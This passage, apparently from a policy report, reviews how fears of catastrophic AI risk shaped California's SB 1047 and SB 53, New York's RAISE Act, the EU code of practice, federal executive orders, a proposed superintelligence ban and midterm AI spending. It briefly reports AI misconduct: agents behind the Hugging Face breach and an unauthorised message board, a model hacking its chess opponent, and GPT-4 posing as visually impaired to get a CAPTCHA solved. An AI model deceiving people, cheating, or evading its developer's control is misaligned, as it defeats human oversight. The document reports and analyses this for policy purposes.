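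The incidents also exposed a weakness in the frameworks, which tied many safeguards to a model's release. These agents did their damage during testing, before customers could use them. Anthropic's Risk Reports now cover some internal models, and OpenAI's November rules begin with training. Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments for models that companies use only internally, so that a developer couldn't avoid the duty by not releasing its most dangerous system.

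## How has the dispute shaped laws on catastrophic risk?

California already requires part of what Amodei wants. Since January 2026, the largest developers have had to publish how they manage risks from models that only their own staff use, and send the state a summary of any assessment they make of those risks. But the law doesn't require them to reduce the risks to any particular level. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill that would have come much closer to requiring that.

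### SB 1047 and the duty to prevent harm

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The risk of human extinction was one of the stated reasons for the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) cited both the pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk in its analysis. It described the targeted models as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". To be covered by the bill, a model would have needed roughly ten times the computing power of any model at the time.

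The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a list of "critical harms" that didn't mention extinction. The list covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on infrastructure or an AI that committed what would be a crime if a person did it, along with other harms of similar gravity. Legislators who thought extinction was a fantasy could still vote for the bill, since an attack on a power grid doesn't require superintelligence.

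The bill would have put duties on a developer at each stage:

1. **Before training,** it had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and write a safety protocol detailed enough for an outsider to check.
2. **Before release,** it had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards.
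3. **If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained,** it could not release the model.
4. **Afterwards,** it had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The ban on release made SB 1047 a bill about preventing harm. Without it, the other provisions could have let a developer discover a serious danger, describe it accurately and release the model anyway.

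The rules covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, at a cost of over $100 million. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could fine the developer up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum fines would be $100 million and $300 million.

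Legislators found it hard to write rules for systems that nobody had built. An early version of the bill exempted developers who could show, before training a model, that it wouldn't have dangerous abilities. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that nobody can test a model that doesn't exist, and the committee removed the exemption. The early version also counted only harms that would have been significantly harder to cause without the model. The committee worried that this might let off the maker of a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because the maker could have done the same harm with a knife.

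The final bill also required less certainty from developers. The June version had required "reasonable assurance" that a model wouldn't pose an unreasonable risk, while the final version required only reasonable care, as negligence law does. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* points out that no developer would have had to prove its model safe or prevent every harm. Critics who said the bill required the impossible had a better case against the early drafts than against the version that reached the governor.

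### Who was for it?

The camps mostly divided over the bill as expected. Hinton and Bengio supported it, and one of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. LeCun, Ng and Andreessen's investment firm opposed it. So did OpenAI, Google and Meta, although the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement the year before. After winning some amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

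The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that the bill would entrench the largest developers. Most of those developers opposed the bill, which seems odd if it would have helped them. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk uses, and that developers would be liable for failing to foresee what other people did with their models.

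Groups that work mainly on present harms didn't treat the bill as a distraction. The Service Employees International Union in California and the Latino Community Foundation supported it, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, was willing to support it with amendments. Bristow and colleagues found this kind of overlap.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

Both houses passed the bill in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and disagreed with anyone who thought there was no problem to solve.

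He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He was partly right. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold from 2027, but not the $100 million cost threshold, so a cheap model built for biology would have stayed outside the rules. But that is a reason to cover more models, and the veto left all of them uncovered.

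Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether people used a system in a high-risk setting, for important decisions or with sensitive data. Those questions are useful for judging a hiring program but less useful for loss of control, which can happen before anyone outside the company uses the system, as it did at Hugging Face. Finally, he wanted rules based on evidence of how AI's abilities were developing.

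*Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), a statement by Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, called the bill the country's most promising opportunity to regulate AI development. Newsom wrote in his veto message that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks from AI in the previous 30 days. So the prominence of the catastrophe debate didn't prevent California from passing laws on present harms that year, although the bill on remote harms failed.

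### "Speculative and remote"

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a policy. Its leaders were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had criticised SB 1047.

In May 2025, California legislators held a hearing on both frontier models and the simpler systems that score job applicants, tenants and defendants. *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper by staff of the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, called the dangers of the simpler systems concrete and common, and those of frontier models "speculative and remote" for the moment. But it added that the consequences of the frontier dangers could be catastrophic or even existential, and asked legislators to consider how to weigh them.

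That July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) took its description of the problem from a report by an international group of experts led by Bengio. A government that acts on thin evidence may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but if it waits for better evidence, it may be too late to act at all. Most of the evidence came from laboratories. In September, the committee listed examples that included a model that cheated at chess by hacking its opponent, and GPT-4 claiming to be visually impaired so that a worker it had hired would solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. The committee acknowledged that experts disagreed considerably about what such behaviour meant for the real world.

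The experts published their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June 2025. Because evidence was scarce, they proposed making developers reveal more of it. They drew a lesson from the tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about cancer. They recommended publishing safety practices, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders evaluate models. They also wanted legislators to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning any danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools such as search engines.

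This is a sensible response to a dispute about evidence, because better information is useful whichever camp is right. But it doesn't settle what a developer must do when the information is bad.

### SB 53 and the duty to publish

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed many of these recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after his veto. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model above the same 10²⁶ threshold must:

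- publish a safety framework and comply with it;
- publish its assessments of catastrophic risk, in summary, whenever it releases a new frontier model;
- send the state summaries of any assessments of risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger;
- let employees who work on these risks report serious dangers without punishment.

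Smaller companies with models above the computing threshold have to report incidents and publish some basic facts, but they don't need a framework.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model evading the control of its developer or user. Meta left this last risk, loss of control, out of its framework in February 2025. Developers can't do that under the law, because it requires them to explain how they manage the risk of a model getting around oversight inside the company.

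In July 2025 the bill had set the threshold at more than 100 people, so the final law covers some smaller disasters. But legislators narrowed other parts of the definition. The July version counted harm from a single incident or from a "scheme, or course of conduct", and the final law kept only the first. If criminals used a model in four separate attacks that each injured 30 people, the 120 injuries could have counted together under the July wording, but the final law would count each attack separately, and none would reach 50.

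Most of the late changes were concessions to the bill's opponents. Legislators removed the independent audits that were to start in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed whistleblower protections for contractors. Developers would no longer have to publish their assessments of internal risks, and would instead give the state confidential summaries. According to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, one of the bill's sponsors said the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments.

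OpenAI opposed SB 53 and argued for a national policy instead. Anthropic supported the bill, telling legislators that without such a law, competition would give companies a growing reason to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

SB 53 does very little about Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 covered only the biggest models. Its main duties also apply only to big companies, although the experts he appointed had warned against thresholds based on a developer's size, citing DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with a very capable model. So that complaint can't be the main reason he vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. The more important difference is that SB 53, unlike SB 1047, never forbids a release.

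### What if a company finds a danger and publishes it?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, objects that SB 53 doesn't require a company to mitigate even a risk that the company itself has found. This is right as a reading of the law. A framework has to describe the company's approach to mitigation, but the law sets no standard for that approach. A developer could report that its model might help people make a pathogen and release it anyway, as long as its own framework allowed this. (Its victims might still have a negligence claim.)

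California's SB 53 makes a company's voluntary safety promises legally binding. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own framework risked mainly embarrassment, and now the state can fine it. This is an improvement, but a company can still change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic dropped its pledge to hold back unsafe models, and nothing in the law prevented it.

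Making promises enforceable may also discourage companies from making them. A detailed framework gives the state more to enforce than a vague one, so a cautious lawyer would advise a company to promise as little as possible. The fines are probably too small for this to matter much yet, since the maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that has to publish a framework.

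The reporting duty also has gaps. It covers loss of control only if somebody dies or is hurt, and nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face breach. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke such deception. The agents' unauthorised message board may or may not meet that definition. The July 2025 version of the bill would have been easier to apply, because it covered a loss of control that only damaged property. Narrowing the bill here seems a mistake, since the breach is the kind of early warning that the experts wanted the state to collect.

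### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act started out stricter than SB 53 and ended up much like it. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 forbade developers to deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. That version dropped the ban, and its maximum fines were $1 million and $3 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

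New York's definition of catastrophic risk now closely follows California's, including the 50 casualties and a model "evading the control" of its developer, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Its deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's, at 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has happened or learns facts that make it reasonable to think so. A shorter deadline therefore wouldn't have made OpenAI report the Hugging Face attack before it knew its agents were involved.

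New York has done more than California to set up supervision of developers. A new office within the Department of Financial Services opened a portal on 10 November 2026, where large developers must register by 1 January, the day the law takes effect. A research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will independently evaluate advanced systems and help the office review companies' frameworks. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state's attorney general announced a unit for AI enforcement on 17 November. The law applies to frontier models that anyone develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York, so it can cover companies based in other states.

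Illinois's law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its requirements are similar to those of the other two laws, but it also requires independent audits of compliance, which California had dropped. The audits should catch a company that publishes a framework and then ignores it, which outsiders would otherwise struggle to notice. They help less if the framework itself is weak, because they only check whether the company follows it.

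Another Californian proposal, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, would have relied on outside checks even more. Under the original 2025 version, the state would have licensed private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers could have used their certificates as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. This would have given companies a strong reason to invite scrutiny, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and victims would have borne the losses from the certifier's mistakes.

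### The European argument over which risks count

The European Union's AI Act does require mitigation. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

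The Act is vague about what counts as a systemic risk, so the European Commission had independent experts, including Bengio, draft a code of practice to fill in the details. About a thousand people and organisations took part in the consultation. The code is voluntary, but companies that follow it can more easily show that they comply with the Act.

Much of the argument over the drafts was about which risks every company should have to assess. The first draft, in November 2024, listed six: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, AI that automates AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, only four were compulsory. Automated AI research was no longer listed separately, and discrimination had moved to a list of risks that companies might consider.

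Several politicians who had negotiated the Act protested that they had meant it to protect fundamental rights and democracy, and that companies shouldn't be free to decide whether to assess risks to either. The final code, published in July 2025, partly met this objection. Companies have to consider whether their models pose systemic risks to fundamental rights or society, but they must assess only four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

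Loss of control, the least familiar danger on the original list, stayed compulsory, while discrimination, which happens now, did not. This is better evidence for the distraction complaint than anything in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, because the two risks competed for places in the same document. It isn't conclusive, because other parts of the AI Act restrict systems that make decisions about jobs, credit and policing, and the drafters could reasonably have thought discrimination belonged there. Present-harm critics could reply that those parts apply to particular uses, while a biased general model can affect thousands of uses at once.

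OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

The code lets companies write their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. It bars them from going ahead with a model that fails those criteria, which is more than any American state demands. But a company that considers loss of control far-fetched can write criteria that its models will easily meet, unless the Commission objects.

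| Law | Risks named | What the developer must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks or autonomous crime | Test, audit, be able to shut down, and not release a model with an unreasonable risk | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage, through weapons, autonomous crime or evading control | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
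| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Register, publish and follow a framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Registration open, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risks from frontier models | Similar to SB 53, plus independent audits | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control, and other systemic risks the company identifies | Assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents | Duties apply since August 2025, with fines scheduled from August 2026 |

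### What each camp got

People who fear a loss of control over AI got that risk written into law in California, New York and Europe within about three years of the extinction statement. They also won requirements for incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, and some oversight of unreleased models. In the United States, they did not win a legal power to stop AI development or release. None of the three state laws requires a licence, and California's doesn't require developers to be able to shut their models down.

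Accelerationists and the industry groups that opposed SB 1047 kept that freedom to release. They also got low fines and an exemption from most duties for companies with less than $500 million in revenue. These laws give little support to Tan's fear that safety rules would crush startups. The industry would have preferred no state laws at all, and Congress could still override the ones that passed.

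Sceptics who wanted better evidence got a fair amount of what they wanted. The California law excludes harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere, covers only foreseeable and material risks, and is designed largely to collect information. Critics focused on present harms got the least from these laws, which don't cover unfair loan decisions or biased hiring tools. They have had more success with separate laws, such as the one New York passed in October 2026 to limit manipulative and flattering chatbots for children.

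American states have required developers to make disclosures, but attempts to require them to prevent harm have failed. Newsom vetoed a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, and New York removed one before its law took effect. California also rejected a modest audit requirement. The pattern across three states is probably weaker than it seems, because New York's final law borrows so much from California's and Europe is a large exception.

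Disclosure is easier to legislate than a ban on release because a legislator can support it without deciding whether P(doom) is 0.1 per cent or 20 per cent, whereas a ban requires somebody to decide how much risk is too much. Disclosure also requires little extra work from companies that already publish most of what the law requires. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed.

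Disclosure only reduces a risk if somebody acts on it, and much of the information these laws require goes only to officials. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed report of a security flaw could help an attacker, but it means the public will depend on a few state employees to recognise a warning and persuade somebody with more power to respond. Starting in January 2027, California's emergency office must give legislators an annual summary of incidents, with the companies' names removed.

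## How has the dispute entered American national politics?

The laws in California, New York and Illinois let state officials fine a company that ignores its own safety framework, but don't clearly give them the power to hold back a dangerous model. Congress could create that power nationwide but hasn't, and since 2025 the Trump administration has been trying to override the state laws.

### The administration's line

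Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. That July the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which presented AI as a race that America had to win and proposed removing rules that slowed AI development. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, was one of three officials who signed the introduction. The plan also addressed remote risks. It recommended testing frontier models for threats to national security and funding research into how people can understand and control AI systems, but it didn't propose any law requiring developers to do these things.

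Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the ban from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trump then tried to block state regulation without Congress through Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, which set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a claim that federal rules can displace laws like Colorado's AI Act.

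Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these later moves is a statute. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, argues that the president can't abolish state laws by himself. But pressure may still weaken state laws even if he is right. The Justice Department and Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's law, and the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court ruled.

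### "Something doomers wanted"

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, models like this reshaped the administration's approach, and officials who were worried about national security began arguing with those who opposed regulation. Some officials talked publicly about an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves medicines.

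By late May the White House had a draft order ready and had invited AI executives to watch Trump sign it. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, writes that the ceremony was called off after a night of lobbying by Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks, who had by then left his post. Sacks reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" on America's lead over China.

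On 2 June, the president signed an order very similar to the May draft. Under Executive Order 14409, security agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. If a model does well enough, its developer may let the government examine it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The May draft had allowed 90 days. Both versions ruled out FDA-style approval for AI. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* quotes the signed order's clause, under which nothing in that part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

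Sacks and his allies seem to have won a short delay and a shorter review, but not to have stopped the order. The ban on licensing was there before they intervened. Andreessen's influence is harder to trace. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, report that he and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million in the midterm campaign, mainly to Republicans. The administration's policy is close to what Andreessen has asked for, but Trump might well have adopted it anyway.

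The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift from AI safety, such as getting systems to share human values, towards security against attacks. The newer focus leaves out much of what the doom camp fears. For example, a model that deceived its developer but was mediocre at hacking wouldn't qualify for review. The service also notes that a developer could decline to take part.

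The arrangement may be less voluntary than it looks. The same analysis mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes heavy regulation, called the order's voluntarism a "continuing fiction", while Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order was voluntary and did almost nothing. Both could be right, since a government that relies on informal pressure can press one company hard and leave another alone. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) quotes two leaders of safety groups, Brendan Steinhauser and Brad Carson, asking Congress to make the reviews mandatory.

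### The White House Accord

The Hugging Face breach and the events that followed increased the pressure on Trump to do more. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Associated Press and Forbes reports, it calls for each company to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

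The accord's external audits go beyond what California requires of developers. Huang, who calls talk of extinction nonsense, and Amodei both signed the accord, which was possible because a company can accept an auditor without accepting any claim about extinction. But a company can stop the audits if it finds them inconvenient, much as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

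Six days earlier, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, had unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House). In their summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, give two definitions of superintelligence, and a system has to meet only one:

- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or somebody could easily modify it to do so.
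- It is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the American government.

The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying such a system. It would also pause development of advanced AI, defined as systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. This threshold is a tenth of California's, and outside estimates suggest that GPT-4 passed it in 2023. Developers would then have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. The department would monitor systems throughout their development, supervise the removal of abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call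 "the corporate death penalty".

The first definition is broader than the usual one because it covers AI that merely matches people. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people or help design biological weapons. OpenAI said in June that one of its models could help novices create known biological threats, so the ban might cover models that already exist. Casar says he doesn't want to pause all AI and is excited about medical breakthroughs, but the ban's scope would depend heavily on how the new department interpreted these definitions.

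The bill has some support inside the industry. The Associated Press article *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, who thinks existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course. Steinhauser, who had wanted mandatory reviews, praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the ban, saying that "a more measured approach is necessary".

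There is a bill closer to what he describes. The FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments from developers of models above 10²⁶ operations. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that it would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". The proposals make quite different assumptions about the danger:

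| Proposal | Who can stop a model | What its supporters have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 and the accord | Formally, only the developer | The main danger is hacking, and companies will cooperate |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | Catastrophe is possible, and officials will see it coming |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The law itself, then a new department | Warnings may come too late, and other countries can be persuaded or held back |

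At the United Nations that week, Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Like Yudkowsky, and unlike the sceptical wing of the anti-doom camp, he expects superintelligence to be decisive. He assumes, however, that the country that builds it will control it, which Yudkowsky denies. If Yudkowsky is right, beating China to superintelligence would be no victory. But America would have given up the advantage for nothing if superintelligence turns out to be controllable and China builds it despite the ban. Sanders and Casar would try to prevent this through treaties and export controls, but the domestic pause would take effect whether or not a treaty was in place.

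### Two networks and one primary

The companies also took their disagreement about regulation into congressional elections, mostly through super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited money to influence them.

Leading the Future wants light rules and a single federal law that overrides state laws. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists its largest donors as Andreessen and Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, who together gave $25 million. Its rival, Public First, wants binding rules for frontier developers. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, although *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that the company ruled out spending the money on elections. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money.

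The two networks' biggest battle was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future tried to defeat Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had co-written New York's RAISE Act. By Sledge's count of federal records, the networks spent $21.3 million for or against him, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries. NDTV Profit puts the spending at $8 million against Bores and $15 million for him.

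He lost, even though his side had spent almost twice as much as the other side. Leading the Future had shown that it could hinder a legislator who regulated AI, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

NDTV Profit reported that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. Sledge found that by late October, only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

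### Who won?

Nobody agrees on how much AI money went into the midterms:

| Count | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Public First's own figures, in NDTV Profit | Public First | Over $63 million |
| NDTV Profit | Leading the Future | At least $54 million |
| Gage, from federal records | Super PACs for stricter rules | $44.4 million |
| Gage, from federal records | Super PACs for lighter rules | $27.9 million |
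| Stan, from the writer Molly White's tracker | AI super PACs in 68 races | $79 million |

Gage counts only independent spending on candidates. This probably explains part of the gap, since a network can also spend in other ways. In every count that lists the two sides separately, the side favouring stricter rules spent more.

Leading the Future did worse than Public First, despite a higher win rate. NDTV Profit reports that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won (85 per cent), compared with 10 of Public First's 17 (59 per cent). But Leading the Future had mostly backed people in safe seats, who would have won without it. Gage counts three competitive general-election races that it entered, and it lost all three. The most expensive was in South Carolina, where by Stan's count it spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data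 Center Darline".

Public First had backed candidates from both parties in a terrible year for Republicans. Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost. Two smaller groups had the best record. They attacked 11 candidates friendly to the industry, all of whom lost. Gage warns against reading much into this, since most of the 11 were Republicans. We can't tell from these records whether the money changed any result in November.

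### What were voters worried about?

AI hardly featured in earlier elections, but in an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said it would do society more harm than good, and 56 per cent said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. These answers are very little evidence of concern about extinction, because someone angry about an electricity bill would give the same ones as someone afraid of a rogue superintelligence.

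Data centres were a large part of how the dispute entered national politics. They use a lot of power and water, and many people don't want one nearby. By Gage's count, voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) objects that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to requirements for local approval. The institute dislikes regulation, but its point is fair. The results are even weaker evidence of what voters think about remote risks, since someone who agrees with LeCun about extinction can still object to a noisy data centre on their street.

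The Israeli news site ynet, summarising an investigation by Politico, credits the safety side's success to turning an abstract fear of extinction into everyday worries about jobs, children and data centres. It reports that no Democratic election advertisements mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, while 659 did in this campaign. This change in message fits what Trippenbach and colleagues found about which messages move people. Many of the advertisements that AI money paid for didn't mention AI. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes one that praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies.

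Associated Press' *Democrats win the US House and Senate* attributes the result to frustration over high prices, the Iran war and corruption. A candidate who wanted AI regulated and won in November may have won because of those issues rather than their position on AI.

None of this proves that voters reject the extinction argument either. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won easily, talked in his victory speech about tech titans who build bunkers while warning of human extinction. William Lawrence won a seat in Michigan after calling for a pause on AI development, though he had built his campaign around opposing local data centres. A race between candidates who agreed about data centres, jobs and prices and disagreed about extinction would better show how much the argument itself affects votes, but there doesn't seem to have been one.

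The midterms show that a politician can campaign for regulating AI and win despite the industry's spending against them. That may matter more in Congress than whether voters know Bostrom's arguments about AI risk.

### Six factions

Gage divides AI politics into six factions. Their goals are summarised loosely here, and the last column matches them to the camps in the wider dispute:

| Faction | Main goal | Nearest camp |
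|---|---|---|
| Tech Right | Light federal rules that override the states | Accelerationists |
| AI Safety | Binding rules for frontier developers, backed by both parties | Doom camp, mostly its less drastic members |
| AI Ethics | Protection from present harms | Present-harm critics |
| AI Populists | Taking power over AI away from the industry | None, though they share some aims with present-harm critics |
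| MAGA Populists | Limits on big technology companies and data centres | None |
| Pragmatists | Bills that can pass | None |

Half of these factions have no settled view about extinction, and scientific sceptics like LeCun have no faction. This allows some unusual alliances. In September, Sanders attended a conference on AI alongside Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have a bill to let victims sue when AI agents hack them. Populists on the left and right both oppose data centres.

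The alliances tend to split when they have to agree on a law. People who want superintelligence banned can campaign with people who want it audited, but a law can't give both groups what they want. AI Populists want to make the industry's money "politically toxic", which is awkward for Public First because much of its support comes from Anthropic, which also needs data centres.

People divide along different lines over whether federal law should override state AI laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, opposes the broad override that Trump's White House has sought. He told a panel in December that states should keep control of matters such as children's safety and fraud while Washington deals with catastrophic risks (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

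### What can the new Congress do?

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists them with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans to join them. Trump has promised to veto bills from the Democratic Congress. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

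The ban on superintelligence has little chance under those conditions. It has gained supporters, including Abdul El-Sayed, the incoming senator from Michigan, who based his own plan on it. But it would need support from many Republicans, and even some people who fear superintelligence think it goes too far. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) argues that the threat of a veto favours a light-touch law. Londono's institute, Cato, wants such a law, but this is also a reasonable forecast of what could pass.

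The FRONTIER Act looked like the natural compromise. Developers would accept federal audits and incident reports, and in return states couldn't add new duties in those areas. But in November, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Safety campaigners have good reason to prefer that version, but it removes much of what the industry would gain from the deal. Obernolte hasn't agreed to it, and without him it will be harder to find the other Republicans it needs. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen House members from both parties, may help find them.

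Investigations are easier than legislation because a committee can issue a subpoena without the president's signature. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A developer might have to explain publicly to Congress an incident it had reported confidentially to California.
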